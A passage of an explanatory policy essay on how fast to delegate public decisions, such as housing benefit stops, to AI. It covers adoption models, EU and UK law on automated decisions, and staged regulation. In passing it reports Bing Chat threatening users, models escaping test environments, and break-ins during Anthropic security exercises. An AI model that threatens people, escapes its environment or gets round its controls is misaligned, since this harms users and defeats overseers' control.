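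When damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth also speeds up adoption, though gradual adoption is still best. If people don't know how large the damage would be, any chance that it is large makes the best delay longer, even when the average damage is small.

### Harm that appears only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this simplification on the grounds that people can often recognise misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans calls this assumption "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) and shows how much the optimal rate of adoption depends on it.

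In Gans's own model, people learn by doing. The model has two periods, and a planner chooses what share x of the economy uses AI in the first one. Full use brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ, AI is harmful and also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner values the second period at a fraction δ of the first. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out after the first period with probability x, which rises from zero with no use to one with full use.

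Suppose b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9. If nobody could learn anything, the planner should use AI whenever b exceeds μd, that is, when μ is below 0.20.

Now suppose the planner can learn and can also stop using AI. Full use in the first period brings b − μd on average. In the second, the planner continues only if no harm has appeared, which has probability 1 − μ. The total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

and this is positive if

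μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9/5.9 ≈ 0.32

A planner who thinks there is a 30% chance of harm should therefore use AI everywhere at once. The first period loses 0.5 on average, but the second more than makes up for this by gaining 0.63, because by then the planner has learned whether to continue.

If the planner can't reduce use later, full use teaches the most but leaves nothing to do with the knowledge. The expected total is now

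(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμx(1 − x)(d − b)

The second term is what the planner gains from learning. It is zero if nobody uses AI, because then nobody learns, and zero if everyone does, because then it's too late. It is largest when half the economy uses it. The best share is

x = ½ + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

This share is 1, or full use, when μ is about 0.12 or lower, and exactly one half at μ = 0.20. When μ passes about 0.23, it drops suddenly from about 41% of the economy to zero, because beyond that point even the best partial use does worse than none, so the planner should choose no use.

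The January 2024 manuscript prints two of these limits differently. Its formula for the reversible threshold has a minus sign in the denominator that should be a plus, based on the payoffs above. The minus sign would raise the threshold from 0.32 to 0.46. The manuscript also puts the upper limit for partial use at 0.27, because it doesn't compare partial use with no use.

### How the two kinds of learning compare

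Gans's framework can also represent learning from laboratory research. The next table uses the same b, d and δ, with a laboratory that has a 50% chance of finding a real harm before the second period.

| How people learn | If they can stop later | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Full use below 0.20 | Full use below 0.20 |
| By using AI | Full use up to 0.32 | Full use up to 0.12, partial use up to 0.23 |
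| In the laboratory | Full use below 0.20; from there to 0.33, wait for the results | Full use below 0.15; from there to 0.33, wait for the results |

When people can reverse their decision and learn only through use, they should move faster than ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests. When they can't reverse it, optimists should slow down whether they learn through use or in the lab, and moderate pessimists who can learn only through use should allow some use. So Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to go slowly does not depend entirely on lab learning, but the case for holding back completely mostly does.

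Suppose the probability μ is 0.18 and the decision is irreversible. If the benefit of one full period is 1, full use now is worth 0.19 and waiting for the laboratory is worth 0.41. Waiting without a laboratory is worth only 0.09, because the planner would know no more in the second period than in the first. Without a laboratory, the planner would do better to start at once with 58% of the economy, which is worth 0.31. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning about harms during the pause.

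Reversibility is worth more than the laboratory in this example. If the planner could stop later, full use at μ = 0.18 would be worth 0.84, 0.53 more than the best irreversible option without a laboratory. The planner should therefore be willing to give up to about half of one period's benefit for the ability to stop later. Croy objected to Collingridge that nobody can tell in advance how much correctability is worth. This model gives a way to calculate that value, but only for someone who already has figures for μ and d.

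Gans argues that laboratories work well when the thing under study behaves the same way outside, as with drugs and building materials, so he doesn't claim that learning by doing is always better. Laboratories work less well when people change their behaviour in response to what is being studied, because researchers then see only the direct effects. Gans's example is education, where AI may make assessment harder and discourage students in the short run but give them new ways to learn later. A housing program has features of both cases. It makes the same errors on a given file in a test as in use, but a test wouldn't show how landlords might rewrite their tenancy agreements in response to it.

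### What a small trial can reveal

The convenient assumption that the chance of discovering harm equals the share of use implies that small trials are nearly useless. Under it, using AI in a tenth of the economy would reveal a real harm only 10% of the time. Some trials do much better. If officers lose their judgement after delegating decisions, careful tests in four of forty districts could show it almost as well as tests in all forty.

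Suppose a trial covering a tenth of the economy has an 80% chance of revealing the harm, and μ is 0.30. In Gans's irreversible case, the planner should stay out at that probability. With the better trial, the sum changes:

- In the first period, the trial loses 0.05 on average.
- There is a 24% chance that it reveals harm. The trial sites are then stuck with AI for another period, which costs 0.09 on average.
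- If it reveals nothing, everyone adopts AI. This brings 0.41 on average, even allowing for harm that the trial missed.

The total is about 0.28, so the trial is worth running. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise recommends running small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, rather than pausing.

Other harms, such as the loss of the shared pool of experienced officers, appear only at scale. A trial in a tenth of the offices would show no such loss even if wider use would cause it, because the other nine-tenths would still be training people. Anyone who put that result into the formula would wrongly lower μ and expand. Before the office treats a lack of observed harm as reassuring, it needs to ask how likely a trial of that size and length would be to reveal each harm.

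### Which decisions to hand over first

Neither model gives one speed for delegation in general. The housing office has to apply them harm by harm.

| Harm | How people would find out | Whether they could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly stopped payments | Tests on old files, then complaints within weeks | Mostly |
| Landlords learning to exploit the program | Use in one district for some months | Mostly |
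| Officers losing their judgement | Tests without the program, over several years | Yes, while other districts can lend officers |
| The shared pool of officers running out | Only after most offices have delegated | Only slowly |

The first two harms fit Gans's reversible case well, which favours using the program soon. Deskilling in one district fits lab learning, because the rest of the country can wait for the results of a long trial there. The last harm is the hardest, because small trials don't reveal it and large ones can't be reversed. For that harm, both models support little beyond the general advice to stop well short of full adoption.

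A fallback changes these answers because it lowers η, the probability of being unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman set η at 50%. If it were 10%, their formula would give full adoption after about 22 years instead of 43 at 2.6% growth, and about 34 instead of 59 at 3.8%. In this model, keeping officers in practice lets the office delegate sooner, though people usually describe it as a brake on delegation because it uses up some of the savings.

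The model also treats η as a constant, although entrenchment makes it rise. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models one way this could happen. Workers become skilled by doing the work, and AI learns from records of what workers did. Using AI makes workers more productive now but may slow the growth of their skill, and it worsens the data that AI learns from. Since no single worker bears the full harm of worse data, people use AI too much, and part of the workforce can end up permanently unskilled and dependent on it. Even a planner who takes the shared harm into account doesn't remove the trap. This suggests that offices can lose the ability to take decisions back from machines through many small steps, none of which looks irreversible.

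### When those who decide don't bear the harm

A planner who counts all the damage would delegate more slowly than firms or offices that count only their own share. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, firms count only the square root of the damage multiple, so a firm in a sector where damage is four times output acts as if it were only twice output. All firms then adopt the new technology by about year 30 instead of year 43 at 2.6% growth, and by about year 40 instead of year 59 at 3.8%. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to adopt AI when they should be among the last. A housing office whose mistakes fall mostly on tenants has a similar incentive to delegate too early.

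Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on use could correct this if the government set it separately for each sector. The right tax is higher where more of the damage falls on others and where switching back is less likely to be possible, so an office that kept its fallback would pay less. But the government would have to know the damage in each sector. If it can't distinguish sectors that precisely, it can still improve matters by temporarily barring the most dangerous ones from using the technology.

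In the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), developers have different beliefs about how risky their systems are, and regulators can't observe those beliefs, so a tax on harm doesn't lead every developer to the best decision. The paper proposes that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited experiment, then use the experiment's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. This achieves the best possible outcome in the model. It resembles learning by doing, except that people outside the experiment aren't exposed to the harm while the regulator learns.

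Experiments create the opposite problem, because everyone benefits from the results but only the participants bear the risk. Gans points out that governments can learn from AI adoption in other countries, and that such spillovers usually lead to too little experimenting. Forty districts might each prefer to watch the other thirty-nine. If they all waited, none would learn anything, and the delay would have the value shown in the last row of the housing office's table.

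### Harms that give no signal and harms nobody has listed

In both models, a disaster shows everyone that the technology is harmful, and they start switching back where they can. Deskilling gives no such signal, since payments go out as usual until the program fails. An office that doesn't test its officers therefore can't treat years without trouble as evidence that delegation is safe.

Even when a harm would eventually become visible, the early years can provide no evidence about whether it will occur. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the probability of disaster falls from 20% to 13% after ten years without one. If the harm can't appear during the first eight years, only the last two count as evidence, and the probability should fall only to about 18%. After twenty years it would be 12% instead of 8%. People who used the original formula, which ignores this delay, would expand use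 of the technology too soon while believing they were being careful.

The "disaster" in Acemoglu and Lensman's model could in principle be a harm nobody has thought of, because the model doesn't need a description of it. But the model does need the disaster's probability, its size, and the time it takes to appear, and nobody has those figures for an unforeseen harm. Someone can still put in guesses and see how the answer changes, but reasonable guesses lead to very different advice, as the range from 24 to 64 years shows.

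Some of the models' conclusions are more reliable than their dates because they hold for any values of μ and d. The planner is never worse off for being able to reverse a handover or find out about harm sooner, apart from what these abilities cost. An office can therefore keep its officers in practice and track what happens to tenants without knowing which harm it is guarding against. The models don't show how much it should spend on this.

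Gans deliberately leaves out one possible harm, the concentration of economic and political power. Gans writes that it isn't clear whether any way of learning about AI, in the laboratory or in use, would help with this harm, and that addressing it probably requires broader changes to institutions. Gradual disempowerment raises the same doubt. Both models rely on a planner who can act on bad news, but a society that had handed over most of its decisions might discover the harm when no one could reverse it any longer.

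## What happened to laws that restricted automated decisions early

Some governments restricted automated decisions long before anyone had measured their effects. France did so in January 1978, and its rule spread to the rest of the European Union (EU), where a version still applies. Because the rule has existed for almost 49 years, it is a rare chance to see how a precaution against delegated decisions works in practice.

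### What lawmakers feared

In March 1974, Le Monde reported on SAFARI, a French government plan to use a single identity number to link the files that different agencies held on each citizen. After a public outcry and an official inquiry, parliament passed the data law of 6 January 1978. When a decision involved judging someone's behaviour, the law barred courts from basing it even partly on an automated profile of the person. Public bodies and private firms could use a profile for such decisions, but not as the only basis. People could also find out and contest the reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

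The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, took up the idea for a directive on data protection. In 1990 it worried that powerful institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and leave them no influence over the outcome. Two years later it added that a computer's output looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The directive became law in 1995, and its Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on an automated evaluation of matters such as their creditworthiness or their performance at work.

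The lawmakers who restricted automated decisions in 1978 had named a kind of harm, but they had little evidence about it, and nobody could have estimated its probability. They could not have known that programs would learn their own rules from data, or that a single company would score most adults in a country. They also had no studies of how well people check a usually reliable machine, because the early warnings about automation complacency in cockpits came two years later.

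The present EU rule is Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It allows solely automated decisions with significant effects only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene and contest the decision.

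### How the test works and where it fails

Stopping someone's rent benefit is plainly a significant decision, so whether Article 22 covers the housing program depends on the word "solely". If "solely" meant that no person took any part, a quick signature on each decision would be enough to put the program outside Article 22. The office has 400 cases a day, and the program gets 2% of them wrong. A careful review takes half an hour and catches 80% of the errors, while a quick signature catches almost none.

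| Arrangement | Officers needed | Wrong decisions a day that take effect | "Solely automated" on this reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the cases | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| One officer signs all of them | 1 | About 8 | No |
| Officers review each case carefully | 25 | 1 or 2 | No |

The office could then avoid the rule by paying one salary, and tenants would gain almost nothing. Careful review would require 24 more salaries, and Article 22 would give the office no reason to pay them.

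The EU's data protection authorities recognised this problem in guidelines finalised in 2018. They wrote that a token human gesture does not take a decision outside Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* describes a more detailed test from Spain's regulator, which also covers the reviewer's training, freedom from pressure and means to do the job. The privacy think tank FPF (2022) reviewed the case law and likewise found that "solely automated" processing can sometimes include human involvement.

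An officer who signs 400 proposals a day would fail these tests. But the tests concern the reviewer's working conditions, and an officer with training, authority and time may still miss most errors. The office would have to plant known errors to find out how many the officer catches.

Courts can also disagree about the same human review. When Uber drivers in the Netherlands challenged the closure of their accounts for alleged fraud, an Amsterdam court accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff had been involved in the decisions. In April 2023, years after the drivers had lost their accounts, the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that this involvement was much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

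Two organisations can also avoid the rule by splitting a decision between them. In 2014, Germany's highest civil court held that a credit score was not an automated decision if a person at the bank then made the final choice. The company that calculated the score did not decide on the loan, and a bank employee did, so neither organisation had to comply.

It is also unclear whether a very simple program decides anything. IAPP's *Automated decision making or automated decision execution* discusses a case from Saxony about whether a tool that applies preset criteria merely carries out a decision people have already made. It warns against always assuming so, since the criteria may be vague enough to leave the tool some choice. If regulators did always assume so, an office could stop payments after every unanswered letter without anyone looking at the tenant's case, and argue that its managers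 had made those decisions when they wrote the rule.

These difficulties matter most where software influences officials without replacing them. *When is a decision automated* compares the legal categories with the systems that public bodies use in migration and asylum cases. Legal protection in these cases depends on whether a decision is "solely automated" or the system counts as "high-risk AI", but software can affect a case in many ways that fit neither description.

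### How the EU's highest court responded

The Court of Justice of the EU closed part of this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

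In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people would have no effective protection, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency that calculated it would not have to tell them. The Court also settled an old argument by ruling that Article 22 of the GDPR is in principle a prohibition, not just a right that people must invoke, so it protects even people who have never heard of it. The practical reason for this reading, according to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, is that companies could otherwise count on people not knowing their rights.

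The SCHUFA judgment also had an effect outside credit. Austria's public employment service had developed a program that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work, in order to direct help to the middle group. The data protection authority banned it in 2020, partly under Article 22, but a court lifted the ban because counsellors made the final decisions. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's supreme administrative court overturned the lower court's ruling and required it to examine how far the program's result determined the counsellors' decisions in practice.

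The Court gave no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. In SCHUFA's case, the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. By that standard, an office with a good program and careful officers could be treated like one that approves whatever its program recommends, unless it has measured which of the program's errors its officers catch.

On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled on what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not, because she could not be expected to understand it. If the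 agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against her rights.

Such explanations could expose the kind of error that starts a chain. For example, the housing program might stop a payment because it recorded the wrong end date for a tenancy. A tenant who is told in a letter that a later date would have kept the payment going can spot the mistake at once. But this right covers only decisions under Article 22, so an office whose officers have a real say in each case owes a less specific explanation, even if the program made the mistake and the officer missed it.

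### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act instead requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, so these rules would normally cover a housing program built with AI in the EU.

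Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine, a weakness the 1995 directive did not address. That is an improvement, but awareness may not help much, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions do not prevent this bias.

Article 14 also does not generally require anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect. It requires two people to confirm matches from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For other systems, it may be enough that an overseer can stop the program and reverse its decisions afterwards. In that case, the housing office could delegate fully and still comply with Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR might prohibit this. The act also does not cover programs that only execute rules written by people, which probably excludes much of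 the simple arithmetic behind earlier benefit failures.

None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. The high-risk rules for systems used for tasks such as credit assessment and recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

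The Commission had proposed a flexible delay. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates make planning easier for companies, but the duties will apply even if no one has worked out how to test an overseer by then.

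An organisation can appoint a human overseer and still have nobody checking the machine's work. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody has explained how companies should meet the oversight requirement or who the overseer should be. McClune describes firms that dismissed experienced staff and now pay some of them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune also cites a report that OpenAI contractors hired to grade a model's answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

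### Britain loosened the rule and the EU may follow

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This writes into law the regulators' position that a person's nominal approval does not count as human involvement. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

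The act also lifts the old restrictions on automating most decisions with significant effects, as long as organisations tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data on health or ethnicity.

If the housing office is British, it could therefore stop some payments overnight and deal with objections afterwards. But many tenants' files contain medical details, because disability affects what they can claim, and decisions based on those details would still need a stronger legal justification. Tenants who read official letters promptly and know their rights are also more likely to notice a mistake and object.

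In the EU, the Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a wider package of changes to data law, but the article was still unchanged in December 2026. The present text gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by machine, while the new version would state when organisations may make such decisions. The proposal would also make the exception for contracts easier to use. Regulators have tended to argue that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work, but under the proposal a lender could automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

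The Commission presented this as a clarification, and some businesses welcomed it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the change would move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

Member states resisted part of the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. A later May draft of the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) kept the wording about a right, but its explanatory part also included the point most useful to businesses, that the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it.

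The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament should settle its own in February, and the two must then negotiate. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), so the final wording is hard to predict.

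### Doubts about human review

In 2022, before today's AI agents, the researcher Ben Green published a survey of 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that the policies relied on people to catch the algorithms' mistakes, which the evidence suggested they mostly could not do. The policies could also do harm, because an agency could cite its human reviewer as a reason to trust a faulty algorithm, then blame the reviewer when the algorithm failed. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that their form of oversight works.

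Most of the evidence in that survey concerned risk scores and similar aids, which give a reviewer one number to consider. Agents that take many steps are probably harder to check, which would strengthen Green's argument.

Some financial regulators now have similar doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, officials of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. This makes sense for a bank that screens millions of payments a day. Nobody could approve each payment, but an executive can answer for the error rate and has a reason to keep it low.

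Accountability works less well for slow harms. If officers take eight years to lose their judgement and the responsible manager stays for only four, the manager benefits from the savings and a successor gets the blame. Accountability also doesn't protect the individual tenant before the payment stops, whereas a reviewer might notice the mistake in time.

There are other reasons to keep the requirement. Human involvement seems to have reduced the errors in Michigan's fraud findings, and reviewing cases gives officers some practice. People who learn that a machine has cut off their income reasonably want to explain themselves to someone who can change the decision.

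The regulators' doubts are therefore a good reason to stop accepting a signature as proof of review, but a weaker reason to abandon review. Green's proposal fits both sides of this dispute fairly well. An office whose officers catch 80% of planted errors has reason to keep their review. If they catch 5%, the office should either change how they work or admit that it has delegated the decision to the machine and protect tenants in some other way.

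### How the early rule turned out

French lawmakers and the Commission identified a real danger. Robodebt and MiDAS later did much of what the lawmakers and the Commission had feared. Both systems used incomplete records to make decisions about people, who then had to prove the machine wrong. The Commission was even more perceptive in its 1992 remark about people giving computers too much weight, but the rule it then proposed covered only decisions made solely by machine, so it missed many cases in which a person defers to one.

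The rule also wasn't designed to prevent slow harms to institutions. A tenant can contest a stopped payment, but can't bring a claim over the office's staff forgetting how to judge difficult cases. The right to human intervention helps a little, because the office must keep someone who can intervene. If 2% of the 400 daily decisions lead to a request and each request takes an hour, one officer can handle them all. The office needs eight experienced officers to run the service without the program, so it could respect every tenant's rights and still have too few officers to do that.

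Authorities seldom enforced the rule for most of its history. The legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave wrote in 2017 that Article 15 had been rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to get round. That year, when the French law was 39 years old, France's data protection authority ordered the higher education ministry to stop allocating places on some oversubscribed university courses by algorithm alone. Enforcement has increased under the GDPR, which allows much larger fines. In 2021, for example, Italy's regulator fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because riders had no proper way to contest automated decisions about their work.

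There is little sign that the rule blocked many useful systems. Credit scoring became routine in Europe, and governments could authorise automation by law. Since 2017, Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions if a law permits them and the official would have had no discretion, as is the case in much of its tax work. Austria's jobseeker program is the clearest example of a system the rule delayed, and the program's value was disputed, partly because it gave women lower scores. Nobody can count the products that companies never built for fear of Article 22, so the rule may have blocked more than is apparent. But for decades one signature could satisfy the rule, so it is unlikely to have stopped much. For the same reason, its small effect is weak evidence that a stricter rule would also block few useful systems.

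Governments could revise the rule, but they did so slowly. The restriction in the French law of 1978 depended on whether the machine's output was the only basis for a decision. The EU kept that test in 1995 and again in 2016, long after the Commission had described how people defer to computers. Judges, not legislators, corrected the rule in the SCHUFA judgment, 45 years after the French law. France relaxed its restriction on public bodies in 2018. Its Constitutional Council accepted the change but ruled that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval, a danger the 1978 law did not mention.

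The recent revisions have come much faster, but not because anyone had learned how the rules worked in practice. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, writing in The Regulatory Review, note that the Commission announced its plan to revise the AI Act before the act was fully in force, and that commentators saw American pressure behind it. Parliament and the Council postponed Article 14 before any organisation had to follow it. The delay also gives offices that hand over decisions now another year before the act requires them to have an overseer, and by then some will have lost the officers best able to do the job.

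## How regulators can act before the evidence is in

The French law of 1978 restricted automated decisions with a single test, and judges took 45 years to correct it. Regulators who know little about the long-run effects of full delegation can instead require organisations to collect the missing evidence, write rules that tighten or loosen as results come in, or require offices to remain able to make their decisions without the machine.

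### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that thin evidence of harm is a reason to pass process rules for AI, because those rules will produce the evidence. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. People often object to early AI rules because nobody has yet shown the harm, but the paper argues that this may be a reason to postpone only substantive rules.

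Enough evidence may not appear unless regulators act. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers tend to study whatever is easy to measure. Firms also have a reason not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer could later show the document to a jury. A clean record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch. At 95% confidence, nine successful flights are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%.

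Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They consider the objection that these duties burden developers, and reply that large companies have already promised to do much of this. Another objection is that the duties will lead to stricter rules, which they say would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers.

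The second reply is stronger than the first. However, treating the cost of some needless paperwork as negligible beside society-wide risks assumes that the paperwork would reveal those risks. Suppose there is a 15% chance that delegation causes slow harm in a housing office, and that noticing it early would avoid £20 million of damage. A duty to test officers that raises the chance of noticing by 20 percentage points is worth £600,000 over ten years (0.15 × 0.20 × £20 million), or £60,000 a year. A vague duty that raises the chance by one point is worth £3,000 a year, and the office could easily spend more than that on filling in the forms.

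Critics of disclosure rules give reasons to expect that the duties will be vague. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes gaps between what rules on training data require and what they are meant to achieve, between the rules and what authorities can enforce, and between compliance and changes in company behaviour. *AI Regulation*, a law article, adds that some of the information may be impossible to collect and that agencies may lack the expertise to check it. A housing office could describe its "human oversight" in two pages without saying what share of the program's errors its officers catch. A regulator that wants that number has to ask for it and specify how to measure it.

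The best-known law of this type is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which argued that carefully designed policy can speed up the science it depends on. The law covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

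California's law would reveal little about slow harm, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Robodebt's unlawful debts exceeded A$1.7 billion, but they built up over several years through individual letters. CalMatters (2025) points out that the law does not apply to systems that governments use to score people for services or accuse them of fraud, so it would not cover the housing program. It probably doesn't cover the break-ins during Anthropic's security exercises either, since they injured nobody and the models are not known to have deceived Anthropic to get round its controls.

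People disagree about how far the state can check what companies report. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify anything, which leaves enforcement to journalists, whistleblowers and a suspicious attorney general. The two partly agree, because Singer and colleagues also want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. Outside researchers can't do the checking instead, since incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

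The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that make the most capable models agree to give independent evaluators access, with some exceptions, and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights counts as an incident, so a wrongly stopped benefit might qualify. But the company that made the model is responsible for reporting, and it may never hear about the tenant. The housing office that delegated the decision is in a better position to report. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had even reasonably stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

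California may soon tighten its AI law, SB 53. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, arguing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises new recommendations, which the state published in November 2026 and which are not yet law. They propose state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments. It came six weeks before the first yearly summary of incidents under SB 53 was due, and because the individual reports are secret, outsiders can't tell how much the law contributed to the change of mind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New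 York and Illinois have already enacted similar laws.

### Staged permits

California has regulated driverless cars in stages since the 2010s. A company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, another to test with nobody at the wheel, and a third to offer the cars to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers. While there is little evidence of how safe the cars are, the company must carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and report collisions within ten days. A company earns the next permit with a good record, and the DMV can restrict or suspend a permit at any time.

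In August 2023, the commission allowed two companies, Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco around the clock. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so the suspension returned it to an earlier stage. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

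The DMV acted much faster than the Australian government did over Robodebt, but it relied on Cruise for its information. The agency said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting, while Cruise said it had shown the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging. A permit system like this needs data that the company can't edit. For a housing office, that data could be appeals recorded by a tribunal.

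Waymo's record is the best argument for granting such permits. The company reports that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, with 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo calculates the comparison itself, though it publishes the data. The distance is still too short for a useful comparison of deaths alone, because human drivers would have had only about 1.4 deaths over it at the national rate Kalra and Paddock used.

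Counting miles can also miss a failure that affects every car at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road to wait for remote staff to confirm what to do. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

The early stages of a permit scheme usually provide little evidence of safety. In 2025 the DMV proposed at least 50,000 test miles per stage for ordinary cars. By the rule of three, completing those miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly every half a million miles. Early stages mainly limit the damage while evidence accumulates. A permit for housing offices would also need a minimum duration, so that slow harms have time to appear.

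### Sandboxes and narrow bans

In a regulatory sandbox, a company whose application is accepted tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. The regulator relaxes some rules and limits how long the trial lasts or how many customers it involves. Afterwards, the product is released more widely, changed or withdrawn. Britain's financial regulator opened an early sandbox in 2016. Under the EU's AI Act, companies in a sandbox that follow the regulator's guidance in good faith avoid fines but must still compensate anyone they harm. The act also allows some tests in real conditions outside a sandbox for up to six months, extendable once by another six.

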